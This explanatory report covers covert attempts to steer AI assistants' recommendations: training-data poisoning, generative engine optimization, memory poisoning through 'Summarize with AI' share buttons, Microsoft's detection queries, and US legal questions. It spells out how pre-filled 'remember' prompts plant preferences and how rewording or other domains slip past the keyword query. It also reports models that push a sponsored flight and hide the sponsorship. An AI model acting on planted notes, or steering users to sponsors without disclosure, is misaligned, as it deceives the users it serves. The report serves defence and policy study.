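# Covert attempts to influence what AI assistants recommend: the cases, how they are detected, and how platforms and the law respond

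## How an AI assistant forms a recommendation, and where outsiders can affect it

An AI assistant is a chatbot or AI search feature that answers questions and recommends products, sources or actions. Examples include ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Baidu's Wenxin. The company that runs an assistant is its provider. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Chinese figures showing that more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI services by mid-2026, and that 76% of them said they use these services to answer questions. Anyone with something to sell or promote therefore has a reason to care what assistants recommend, and some have tried to change the recommendations without telling users. Such an attempt counts as covert influence when it is hidden from the user, the provider or both.

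When someone asks an AI assistant which fitness tracker to buy, the reply can draw on what the model learned in training, standing instructions, stored facts about the user, and web pages. Different people can influence each of these sources.

| Step | Who can change it | Who could notice | How long a change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The provider; anyone whose text gets into the training data | The provider, if it audits the data; users hardly ever | Until a new model replaces the old one |
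| System prompt | The provider | The provider's staff; users usually cannot read it | Until someone edits the prompt |
| Memory | The user; an outsider whose page or link the assistant reads | A user who looks through the stored entries | Until someone deletes the entry |
| Retrieved pages | Site owners, people who post on other people's sites, marketing firms | Site owners, the provider, a user who opens the sources | As long as searches keep finding the page |
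| Written answer | The provider directly; outsiders only through the earlier steps | The user, who sees the result but not what it left out | One conversation |

### What the model learned in training

A model already favours some brands before anyone asks it about fitness trackers. In pretraining, it learns to continue text from a huge collection of documents. The provider then tunes it on example answers, and after that on pairs of answers in which one is labelled "better". Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, followed brand preferences through these stages. When Parikh told 102 models to name a watch brand, the most common answer was Rolex, but when Parikh asked for a recommendation and then a single pick, it was Seiko. The two answers differed in 26 of 42 product categories. In three open models that researchers can inspect stage by stage, training on the answer pairs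 shifted the pick the most, by 11 to 24 percentage points, although the pairs contain almost no brands. Parikh suspects that the shift comes from the AI models that judge which answer is better, but has only partial evidence for this. If that is right, a provider can tilt its model's recommendations without meaning to.

The effect of such leanings depends on the question. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that familiar brands won almost every time when products were otherwise identical, but lost this advantage when the products differed in quality. Somebody who asks about fitness trackers without giving any specifications leaves the assistant with less to compare, so the leaning can affect the answer more. The assistant may also rely on the leaning alone, without looking anything up. In Parikh's spot check, Claude Opus 5.5 could search the web for all 42 categories but did so for none.

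Outsiders can affect training through data poisoning, which means putting false or slanted material where a model will learn from it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 planted documents compromised models of both 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Later tuning does not reliably remove the effect. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the planted behaviour survived it. These experiments planted backdoors and other hostile behaviour, and they do not show that a seller has ever used poisoning to change how a model recommends a brand. A seller who tried would have to wait for the next model to see whether it had worked.

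Chinese sources also use "poisoning" for material meant for the retrieval step. In an interview for Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an article on the contest behind AI recommendations, Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology wanted this distinguished from the poisoning of training data. Lian compared most cases to giving the model a doctored reference room.

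### Standing instructions and stored memories

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the provider that the model reads before every conversation. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which this prompt made the model a booking assistant for a travel site with sponsorship deals. The user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model had two comparable flights to offer, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 and another at $500 to $700. Ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored one in 46.9% of trials. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the figure fell to 1.0%. Asking for a table is a fairly easy defence, but a user has to suspect something first. In a related test, the user had already chosen the cheaper airline. When these models brought up the sponsored flight anyway, they failed to disclose the sponsorship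 clearly in 72% of cases.

Memory consists of facts and preferences that an assistant stores about a user and applies in later conversations. For example, if a user once mentioned swimming, the assistant should suggest waterproof fitness trackers. In memory poisoning, outsiders get the assistant to store a planted instruction or claim as if it were the user's own preference. They usually do this through prompt injection, which means placing text in a link, page or document that the model treats as an instruction, though the user never meant to give one. Microsoft has found companies trying this through "Summarize with AI" links.

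An ordinary injection affects the conversation in which the model reads it, but one saved to the assistant's memory can also affect later conversations. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a marketing page that gets the assistant to save a note that the user prefers Brand X drinks. For the attack to work, the assistant must store the note, retrieve it in a later conversation and then act on it. In the paper's tests of conversational behaviour, the memory system retrieved planted notes at least nine times in ten when the later conversation was on the same subject, and less than one time in ten when it was not. A planted preference for one tracker brand could therefore have no effect during months of conversations about other subjects, then influence the answer when the user asks which tracker to buy, long after they have forgotten the page.

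### Retrieved pages and the written answer

Retrieval is the step in which an assistant fetches web pages or documents and bases its answer on them. Most commercial effort goes here, under the name generative engine optimization (GEO): writing or placing content so that AI assistants cite or recommend it. GEO can be honest or deceptive. It is also less certain than its sellers suggest, because a page has several hurdles to clear. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, writes the chance of a citation as a product:

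Pr(page cited) = Pr(assistant searches) × Pr(page retrieved, given a search) × Pr(page cited, given retrieval)

In one study that Martinez reviews, ChatGPT ran no web search in 57.8% of repetitions. If a tracker maker's page turned up in half of the remaining runs and ChatGPT cited it in half of those, the page would be cited in about one answer in ten.

The best-known figure in the trade, a gain of "up to 40%", measures only how much a model uses a page it has already been given. In the experiment behind it, a model received five documents, one of which had been rewritten. Adding quotations raised that document's share of the answer, weighted by position, from 19.3% to 27.2%. In a later test that included search and ranking, rewriting the body text reduced the page's final citations by about 6%.

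People can also place content on sites they don't own. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites a finding that around 30% of the citations in AI answers to political queries lead to user-generated content, which anyone with an account can supply. In *GEOHunter*, Tang and colleagues mapped a paid network that publishes on three platforms for user-generated content in China. Its accounts on Bilibili, the best-documented of the three, have a median of nine followers, so the articles can hardly be meant for human subscribers. Network accounts wrote 4.5% of the pages that nine assistants cited in reply to shopping questions. Counting every page that names a client of the network raises the share to 20%, but that includes genuine press coverage.

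Any single page may quickly lose its place among the sources an AI assistant cites. Martinez reports an audit in which only 18% of the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews were the same two months later, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results. Sellers respond by publishing many articles over long periods. Among clients with at least fifty articles in the Chinese network, the median length of each client's longest campaign was 196 days.

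Once the model writes its answer, the usual measure of success is the visibility rate, the share of repeated answers to a question in which a given brand or source appears. The network's clients had a visibility rate of 52%, compared with 68% for the leading brands in the same categories. Answers named a client 59% of the time when a cited page did so, and 15% when none did. Tang and colleagues describe this only as an association, and some clients might have appeared anyway. Clients with more articles did no better than clients with fewer.

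A user can check the fitness tracker answer by opening its sources. This shows whether the model misreported them, but does little to reveal when articles agree because one firm commissioned them all. Lian suggests watching for unnatural certainty, such as several assistants describing a new brand as the settled choice in nearly the same words.

### The dispute over where optimization ends

GEO sellers present their work as the next stage of search engine optimization (SEO), the business of getting pages to rank high on Google. Deloitte tells business clients that GEO is the evolution they need to survive the move to AI assistants. Within the trade, Similarweb's *Black Hat GEO* distinguishes ordinary practice from tactics that hijack answers, but it is hard to say where ordinary practice stops. In a Wall Street Journal column reprinted by Mint, Christopher Mims describes how the firm First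 Page Sage puts a "brand authority statement" on at least ten websites, usually ones owned by its other clients. Repeating the phrase "highest-rated for sciatica" on enough company blogs can lead ChatGPT to recommend a particular hot tub. Nick Koudas, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Mims that a model is easier to influence on subjects where it has little information, which helps obscure makers of specialised goods.

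Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, dispute that GEO is a continuation of SEO. In their example, a user asks ChatGPT for the best office chair, and a retailer has hired a GEO firm to get its chairs into the reply. On a results page, the user could see labelled paid placements next to the other results. In the assistant's reply, the paid material serves as unlabelled evidence, shaping which facts the model uses and which chair those facts seem to favour. They also argue that if hidden promotion works better than open advertising, firms that hide their motives will push out firms that do not.

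They also argue that GEO concentrates power. An assistant passes only its few top-ranked documents to the model, so a small change in a page's score can get it included, and when millions of people use the same assistant, that change affects all of them at once. Users cannot contest the selection because they never see the documents that were left out. The evidence for this argument is thinner. Wen and colleagues put 30 questions to seven models in two wordings and compared the sites cited. Every rewording changed the list with the Gemini models, and 13% did with GPT-4o. But they report no baseline of the same question asked twice, and Martinez cites a study in which identical prompts, repeated within a day, shared only about 34% to 42% of their sources. Much of the difference may therefore be ordinary variation between runs. If the sources change this readily, a seller will also find it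 hard to stay among them, which somewhat weakens the concern about concentration.

Wen and colleagues' case on disclosure holds up better against objections. One objection is that citations already let users check. They answer that citations show only what the assistant used, not what it passed over. Another is that labels inside answers would be unreliable because detectors would wrongly flag a large share of honest items. They would accept fewer labels for more accuracy, and would add them only when there are clear signals, such as affiliate links or a page's own sponsorship markup. That is sensible, though it misses sellers who leave such signals out. A third objection is that better filters will solve the problem, but filters are mainly designed to catch false or malicious text, and a paid article may be neither.

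### False, hidden, unpaid-for: tests that come apart

Much of the quarrel comes from people applying different tests and calling each of them "manipulation".

Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor who now works in legal public relations, told Beijing Youth Daily that the only test that matters is whether the content is false, and that false praise counts as much as smears. An invented ranking of fitness trackers fails that test even if it is clearly labeled as an advertisement.

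*Is it hidden?* A tracker maker could publish an accurate page containing a hidden instruction for AI models to recommend its product. The page would make no false claims and involve no outside payment to disclose, but readers wouldn't see the instruction. A company can also hide that it is behind a text. CUHK Business School describes promotional exchanges in which one account asks a question and another recommends its own products in reply. Readers can see the whole exchange without realizing that one company is behind both accounts.

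Tang and colleagues ask whether the payment is disclosed, following the Chinese rule that people must be able to recognise advertising as such. They therefore count an unlabelled paid article as covert advertising "even if accurate", though it would pass Fu's test. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that ChatGPT may show some users labelled ads below its responses, while Anthropic promises no ads in Claude. A label on somebody else's web page offers weaker protection, because the model can use the article and leave out the label.

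Martinez proposes that optimization is legitimate only if a page meets four conditions: the facts stay true, the evidence is authentic, the text contains no hidden commands, and the author discloses commercial intent and treats competitors fairly. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) draw the line at intent instead. Intent may well be what matters morally, but their own examples show that readers cannot determine it from the page. The rewritten pages they study stay true to the originals and do not need hidden instructions, and the features that make them more prominent, such as statistics and citations, are also found in good, honest pages.

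### Whose consent is missing

Covert influence can bypass the user, the provider or the owner of the site that carries the content, and often more than one of them. In the Mumbai experiment, the travel site ran the assistant and wrote the sponsorship into its instructions, so only the traveller didn't know about it. A poisoned memory is hidden from both the user and the provider. A company that rewrites its own product page automatically has the site owner's consent, and First Page Sage's other clients presumably agree to carry its phrases. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines a route into training data in which an adversary plants text on pages it doesn't own or operate. The paid Chinese articles appear on platforms open to anyone, and the platform's owner can also be the assistant's provider. Baidu runs both Wenxin and Baijiahao, the publishing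 platform that supplied 27% of Wenxin's citations in a pilot set of test questions and 41% in a second set.

Even the company that benefits may not know what was done, because, as Tang and colleagues point out, a brand can buy distribution from an agency without learning how the agency carries it out. As a result, according to Beijing Youth Daily, when an answer turns out to be tainted, the brand can blame the GEO firm, the GEO firm can say it merely optimized content, and the platform can say it only crawled what was there.

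## Share buttons that plant instructions in an assistant's memory

Microsoft security researcher Noam Kochavi came across commercial memory poisoning while searching email for links that open an AI assistant and direct it to a malicious website. As Kochavi explains in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026), many of the links were harmless, because assistants deliberately allow prompts to be written into links. One prompt stood out because it contained the word "remember". It belonged to a respectable-looking education service, whose website had "Summarize with AI" buttons that linked to all the major assistants with a prompt already written.

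Kochavi's team widened the search, and Microsoft published the results in February 2026. The team examined 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic and found about 50 distinct prompts meant to get a company into an assistant's memory. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft lists link formats that open Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. Most of the published examples are instructions to treat a site as a trusted source, but the most aggressive prompts put whole paragraphs of sales copy into memory. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, incorrectly reports "over 50 companies" instead of about 50 prompts.

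### From a click to a stored preference

A shop that sells fitness trackers might put a "Summarize with AI" button under one of its reviews. The button is an ordinary link to an assistant's website, with a prompt written into the address after the question mark. When a reader clicks it, the browser opens the assistant in the reader's account and the prompt appears in the input box. The prompt contains a request to summarize the review, followed by a request to remember the shop as a trusted source on trackers.

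According to Microsoft, the prompt then runs without a further click. Its researchers demonstrated this with an invented productivity website. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes the screenshots, in which the assistant is already replying while the prompt is still in the box. A memory entry then lists the website as the user's preferred source of productivity advice, though the user had expressed no such preference.

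The request works because users tell an assistant what to remember by talking to it, so a sentence the shop puts in the user's input box looks just like one from the user. Willison (2024) showed how ChatGPT's memory feature worked at launch. The model had a tool called "bio", and whatever it wrote there appeared in the text it received at the start of later conversations. The shop's claim would therefore appear alongside genuine facts about the user. ChatGPT later gained a second kind of memory, which Willison describes as a detailed running summary of earlier chats.

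MITRE, an American non-profit, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Microsoft classifies the buttons under ATLAS entry AML.T0080, which it calls "Memory Poisoning". MITRE's own name for the entry is *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, and it also covers instructions that persist only within one conversation thread. A narrower entry, AML.T0080.000 (*Memory*), covers changes that carry over into future sessions, with examples ranging from leaking private conversations to promoting someone's hidden agenda. The shared label helps security teams compare reports, but it is not evidence that a given assistant will store the instructions in a button.

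### The tools and their makers' defence

Microsoft traced the buttons to freely available tools, in particular a software package named after CiteMET, a marketing method. *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* (Yesilyurt, 2025) introduced the method in June 2025 for publishers losing visitors from Google. The name stands for "Cited, Memorable, Effective, Trackable". Yesilyurt compared the method to building an email list and supplied sample prompts, a link generator and a WordPress plugin. He suggested that online shops could promote the buttons before Black Friday, so that assistants would already have the shop in memory when customers started asking what to buy.

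The package comes from LLMrefs, a company that tracks brands in AI search. Berry (2025), in *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons*, explains that the package builds links for at least eight AI services from one template. The sample template includes a request to remember the brand as an expert. Berry warns marketers against prompts that tell an assistant to ignore its previous instructions, because the platforms detect them. That leaves polite requests, which are much harder to distinguish from something a user might really want.

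Other tools make similar buttons. A button that only asks for a summary plants no instructions in the assistant's memory. AInauten's *AI Summary Widget*, a free generator with an editable prompt, was online in March 2026, a month after Microsoft's report. Microsoft at first also named Yesilyurt's link generator, *AI Share Button URL Creator*, in its post, but a copy of the post from September no longer lists it. The generator was still online in April and still promised to build a brand's presence in "AI memory".

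In reply to Microsoft, the prompt engineer behind CiteMET told de Wet (2026), in *Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild*, that "remember" was never intended to be coercive. But Microsoft objected mainly to concealment, and a request can go unnoticed even if it is gentle. Microsoft compared the prompts to adware, which gets onto people's computers without their clear knowledge or consent.

Casey Markee, a consultant to food bloggers, offers a fuller defence in Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*. Markee accepts that invisible commands on a web page are prompt injection, but argues that a visible, pre-filled prompt is closer to a bookmark. One of the examples is a button on the recipe site Platter Talk. Its prompt asks for a summary of an air fryer cod recipe and also asks the assistant to associate the site with expertise in such recipes "for future reference". The reader, Markee writes,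 can run this prompt, edit it or ignore it. (Nothing connects Platter Talk with Microsoft's 31 companies.)

This defence depends on the reader being able to read the prompt before sending it. If the prompt runs as soon as the reader clicks, as Microsoft and Kochavi describe, they see it only afterwards. The button's label also matters. Some of the buttons Markee describes are labelled "Remember this site", so anyone who clicks them has a fair idea of what will happen. "Summarize with AI" gives no hint of a lasting change, even when the link is identical.

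### What a keyword search finds and misses

Microsoft published its detection method as a set of queries for Defender, its security product. Companies can run them on their email, their Teams messages and their logs of clicked links. A query flags a link if it meets three conditions:

- The domain contains one of seven names: copilot, chatgpt, gemini, claude, perplexity, grok or openai.
- The address contains a prompt in a field labelled "q" or "prompt".
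- The prompt contains at least one of seven words: remember, memory, trusted, authoritative, future, citation or cite.

If someone emails a colleague a link that opens ChatGPT and asks it to compare three fitness trackers, citing a source for each claim about battery life, the query flags the link. The domain matches, the prompt is in the right field and it contains "cite", although nobody has asked the assistant to store anything. The query would also flag an innocent question about the future of wearable devices.

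The tracker shop's button could get past the same query if the shop reworded the second half of its prompt. The button's link also opens ChatGPT, and the prompt is in the right field. But if the second half asked the assistant to note down the shop as this user's favourite place for advice on trackers, the meaning would hardly change, yet none of the seven words would appear and the query would miss the link. Kochavi says the listed words are the ones that lead an assistant to use its memory, so rewording might make the planting less reliable. Microsoft gives no figures on that.

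One common pattern listed in Microsoft's post is that every prompt contained a phrase such as "remember" or "as a trusted source". This is at least partly because the researchers selected prompts by words like these. Their count would therefore miss companies that phrased the request differently.

Berry's article gives link formats for six AI services, and the published queries would also miss three of them even if the prompt said "remember". The queries don't cover x.com, which the Grok links use, or google.com, which the links to Google's AI Mode use. The Gemini links put the prompt in a field the queries don't check. Microsoft or its customers could fix this in minutes by adding the missing domains and field names. Reworded prompts are a harder problem, because every word added to the list will also flag more honest links.

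Microsoft doesn't report its queries' false positive rate or the share of planted prompts they miss. False positives are a fairly small problem, since an analyst can read the whole prompt in the link and dismiss it. Misses matter more because the queries cover email, Teams and clicks that Defender records, while many of the buttons are on public websites. To find those, Microsoft suggests applying the same logic to browser histories and web proxy logs, which record the pages that employees visit. A correct match proves only that someone received or clicked a link, so an analyst has to check the assistant's memory to find out whether it stored anything.

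### Attempts, with little evidence of success

Microsoft's study documents attempts, but it does not report how often an assistant stored the planted claim or whether any recommendation changed as a result. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The post's story about a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider on advice from a manipulated assistant is hypothetical. Microsoft also does not say how many links it examined in total, so readers cannot calculate a rate from the 50 prompts.

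The companies remain anonymous. Kochavi said on the podcast that the links show exactly which website and article they promote, but that the team "had to scrub that" before publishing. Outsiders therefore cannot check the examples or ask the companies what they intended. Kochavi did not think the practice was currently illegal (see the next section).

Microsoft has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells both an AI assistant and the product that runs the detection queries. A later copy of the post includes an invitation to try Copilot Chat. This interest calls for more caution about the post's broader claims, such as the warning that "your AI assistant may already be compromised", which the data cannot support for any particular reader. It does not cast doubt on the counts, and any Defender customer can run the queries on their own email.

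The marketers' evidence that the buttons work is weaker still. Yesilyurt showed screenshots of visits from AI assistants, with no comparison group. Markee reports that visits from ChatGPT to Leite's Culinaria, a well-known food blog with such buttons, rose from 232 to 1,835 between one winter and the next. But more people were using AI assistants anyway, and the blog had also added written summaries to some of its pages. Markee also compared two recipe pages, and the one with buttons but no written summary lost 17% of its clicks from search. Visitors to the recipe pages mostly used the buttons to ask about replacing ingredients (5,416 clicks) and less often to get summaries (745). Markee concludes that there is no evidence the buttons increase citations at scale.

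Laboratory tests suggest that planting instructions can work very well under favourable conditions. In experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-5.5 stored planted memories in up to 99.8% of trials and Kimi-K2.6 in 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 out of 200 in a set of tests about agents' actions. When a separate program managed the memory, 41% to 74% of the conversational tests ended in the behaviour the attacker wanted. But these researchers hid their instructions in documents and used an automated search to find wording that worked. A share button instead puts a plain request in the user's own input box, which could work better or worse. The gap between models means the same button might succeed with one assistant and fail with another.

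### Filters, logs and a memory the user can read

In its February post, Microsoft said that Copilot filters prompts for known injection patterns, separates the user's instructions from outside content, and lets users see and delete what it has stored. Separating instructions from outside content is a sensible defence against commands hidden in a web page or document, but it works less well against share buttons, because their text arrives as if the user had typed it. To separate that text too, an assistant would have to treat any prompt filled in by a link as outside content until the user confirmed it.

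In June, Microsoft (2026) described further protections for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Classifiers inspect content and remove suspected injections before anything enters memory. Another check, called Task Adherence, compares each explicit request to store something with what the user appears to want. Copilot also records every memory change in the organization's audit log, which security staff can search. This improves on searching for keywords in links because the log includes a change however the prompt was worded, though staff must still work out whether the user wanted the change.

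Task Adherence, like content separation, may have trouble with share buttons because the request is in the user's message. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes a related trick, in which a document tells the assistant to save a false claim as soon as the user answers "yes" to an ordinary question, so the change seems to follow from something the user said. Microsoft gives no test results for its new checks. Pulipaka and colleagues tested other defences and found that some reduced the planting but held up poorly across models and against attackers who adapted. They also point out that when a separate program updates the memory after a conversation, the assistant has already processed the planted text before that program runs.

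One of Microsoft's design principles is that every memory should carry a record of where it came from. A user could then easily recognise and delete an entry marked as coming from a button on the tracker shop's website. Microsoft presents its principles as the direction it is heading in, so Copilot may not work this way yet.

For now, much depends on users checking for themselves. Microsoft advises them to hover over a link before clicking and to review their saved memories from time to time. Hovering is little use on a phone, where Berry says most AI use takes place. How much a review reveals depends on the assistant. ChatGPT users can edit their saved memories, but a 2026 reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories* distinguishes these from an automatically generated overview of past conversations. Glasp, a software vendor, describes ChatGPT's summary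 page as a report about the memory, not the memory itself. Claude keeps individual entries, according to *Claude vs ChatGPT vs Gemini Memory*, a comparison by another vendor, MemoryPlugin. If these descriptions are right, a planted preference should be easier to find in Claude than in ChatGPT's summary.

Other providers' defences against attacks through share buttons are harder to assess. The Decoder mentions BrowseSafe, a system Perplexity built to protect AI browser agents from manipulated web pages, but a share button can plant instructions without a manipulated page. It also reports that OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection can probably never be eliminated.

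## Whether planting instructions in someone's assistant is illegal in the United States and Britain

Kochavi doubts that these buttons are illegal. That seems right under American anti-hacking law, less certain under the British equivalent, and probably wrong under consumer law. No known ruling in either country deals with a share button, so these conclusions rest on the wording of statutes and on cases about related disputes.

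Suppose a woman reading the tracker shop's review clicks "Summarize with AI". Her assistant summarizes the review and also saves a note that she trusts the shop's advice on fitness trackers. She didn't ask for the note and doesn't notice it. The assistant's provider stores the note on its servers, so the dispute involves the provider as well as the shop and the user.

### Who accessed the computer

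Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in the 1980s to stop people breaking into computers. Its best-known offence, set out in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access, and thereby obtaining information. Both parts would be hard to prove against the shop. It is doubtful that the shop accessed anything, and it added information to the memory of the user's assistant without taking any out. Exceeding authorized access can include altering data, but this offence still requires obtaining information.

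The closest ruling on access is *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an optional assistant that can shop on the user's behalf. Amazon told Perplexity to keep it out of the Amazon store, sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction in August. Comet's assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for navigating the store. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool.

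Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, according to Konnath's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* (2026). The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit is not over, because the August ruling sent it back to the district court and the judges had assessed only Amazon's likelihood of winning on the evidence so far. Amazon could still turn to other claims, such as breach of its terms of service, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

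The tracker shop could borrow Perplexity's argument, because the user opened the link in her own browser and account, and the shop's computers never logged in to anything. But Perplexity's users wanted the assistant to shop for them, whereas this user did not want the note. The judges also left open whether a company could control an assistant so closely that the company itself gains entry. The shop has very little control over the assistant as a whole, but it wrote the sentence that produced the note. In McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Eric Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what software companies do to help their users, without a clear rule to guide them.

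An older case from the same court is less favorable to the shop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power, which ran a site that combined people's social media contacts, caused promotional messages to go out through Facebook. The court held Power liable for continuing after Facebook had sent it a cease-and-desist letter, even though Facebook's users had agreed to share the promotion. The judges in Amazon's case distinguished this precedent but did not overrule it. An AI provider that had told the shop in writing to stop might therefore have a better claim than one that had not.

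California's computer-access statute is broader. Its definition of access includes causing input to the "memory functions" of a computer, which in a 1987 law means computer memory in general. Amazon's claim under this statute also failed, because the judges again considered the user responsible for the access. The shop would find it harder to argue that the user was responsible, because the user wanted a summary, not the note that the shop meant to create.

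### Damage without a break-in

One CFAA offence fits the example better because it does not require access. It applies to anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causes damage, without authorization, to a protected computer. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected.

*Ignore Prior Instructions*, by the Cornell undergraduate Thej Khanna, raises two doubts about applying the CFAA to planted instructions: whether ordinary language falls within the statute's list, and whether someone who plants text has caused the result when an AI agent's own decision comes in between. The first doubt seems slight, because "information" is on the list and a prompt is plainly information. The second is more serious, but an old case helps the prosecution. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) points to *United States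 v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose program copied itself across a network and caused damage without further direction from him. A court could treat the assistant's step in the same way, although Morris's program did not need anybody to click.

Under the Act, damage means "any impairment to the integrity or availability of data", programs, systems or information. A prosecutor would argue that the note impaired the integrity of the user's stored preferences by adding one she does not hold. The shop would reply that the memory feature worked as designed, since it stored one more line, left the existing entries intact, and lets the user delete the new one in seconds. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court associated "damage" and "loss" with technological harms such as corrupted files. This favours the shop, because the false note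 did not corrupt any files.

If the wording of the CFAA leaves real doubt, judges resolve it in the defendant's favour under the rule of lenity. They do so in civil suits too, because the same words define the crime. The shop must also have intended to cause the damage, not just to plant the note. A marketer who thinks of the note as a bookmark could plausibly deny that intent, although an internal message about getting into customers' memories without their noticing would undermine the denial.

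Someone who sues privately must also usually show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. "Loss" covers the reasonable cost of responding to the offence, assessing the damage and restoring the data, along with revenue lost because service was interrupted. If the user paid $60 too much for a tracker and spent five minutes cleaning up her assistant's memory, the overpayment probably isn't a loss, since nothing interrupted the service, and five minutes of her time is worth far less than $5,000.

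The provider could meet the Act's $5,000 loss threshold more easily. In Amazon's case, the district court accepted that the time employees spent building tools to detect and block Comet cost well over that amount. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether such costs qualify. A provider whose engineers had investigated a wave of share buttons could offer the same kind of evidence. The Act also lets people sue without meeting the financial threshold in a few situations, including when an offence potentially impairs someone's medical diagnosis or treatment. That exception could apply to the health companies in Microsoft's study if a planted recommendation affected a patient's care.

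Prosecutors don't need to show a $5,000 loss, because intentional damage can bring up to a year in prison even without any of the listed harms. The maximum rises to ten years if, for example, the damage affects at least ten protected computers within a year. Attempts are also crimes, so someone whose button fails could still be prosecuted. According to Ballard Spahr, President Trump ordered the Attorney General in June 2026 to prioritize CFAA enforcement against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. The order may affect which cases prosecutors choose, but it does not change what counts as damage.

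### "She clicked, and she could read it"

The shop's most natural defence is that the user authorized everything, because she clicked the button and could have read the prompt. In Microsoft's demonstration, hovering over the button showed the full link, including the request to remember the site. The provider could also seem to have agreed, since its assistant accepts such links.

A click proves consent only to what the person had reason to expect. Opening an infected email attachment also takes a click, but nobody treats that as permission to install a virus. The user here had agreed to a summary. The shop would have a very strong defence if it could show that she had read the prompt before sending it. Otherwise, the fact that the prompt was visible shows only that she could have read it.

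That defence may be enough in a criminal trial. Prosecutors have to prove the lack of authorization beyond reasonable doubt, and a company that leaves its instruction in plain text looks less like an intruder than one that hides it in white text on a white page. It is weaker in consumer law, where the main issue is what an ordinary person would understand from the button.

### The case for treating text as a break-in

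Scholars who want computer-crime law to cover prompt injection usually begin with *Van Buren*. A police sergeant in Georgia took money to look up a licence plate in a database he could use for his job. The Supreme Court held that this did not exceed his authorized access. It asked whether the gates were up or down, meaning whether a person can get into that part of a computer system, regardless of motive.

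Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that an AI model's built-in restrictions are gates too. He compares getting around them to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for something else, such as a name, to make the database reveal or change protected data. Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of the CFAA, regards SQL injection as unauthorized and illegal. Kilovaty argues that if that is right, the law should treat someone who words a prompt to defeat a model's restrictions the same way.

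Kilovaty was writing about users who trick a model into producing forbidden material, such as malicious code. His argument fits the tracker shop poorly, because asking an assistant to remember something bypasses no restriction when the feature is meant to save things on request. Kilovaty also acknowledges Kerr's distinction between a real barrier and a mere "speed bump", which is hard to apply to a model whose refusals vary with the wording. His argument would fit better if a provider blocked memory requests that arrive through links and a shop reworded its prompt to get past the block. The block would be a restriction, and the rewording would be evidence that the shop knew about it.

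Khanna reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about current law. The person who plants an instruction writes it in their own content, and the assistant has permission to read it, so nobody bypasses a restriction on access. Khanna would therefore extend "exceeds authorized access" to cases in which someone makes an authorized system act outside the user's objectives. This usefully puts the user's wishes at the centre, but it is worryingly broad. An honest but persuasive product page can lead a shopping agent to buy something its user would not have chosen, and a criminal statute should not leave the page's author guessing whether that is an offence.

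The judges in Amazon's case similarly worried that Amazon's reading of the law might expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity. Civil-liberties groups had urged them to reject that reading, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. Goldman sees a dilemma because websites need legal backing against hostile visitors but will claim more control than they need if the law lets them.

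Khanna's other, more modest proposal is that companies that deploy AI agents should owe users a duty to take reasonable precautions against planted instructions. The proposal has a loose precedent in the Federal Trade Commission's 2003 settlement with the clothing company Guess, which had failed to protect customers adequately against SQL injection. The duty would need a legal basis other than the CFAA, which rules out lawsuits over negligent software design.

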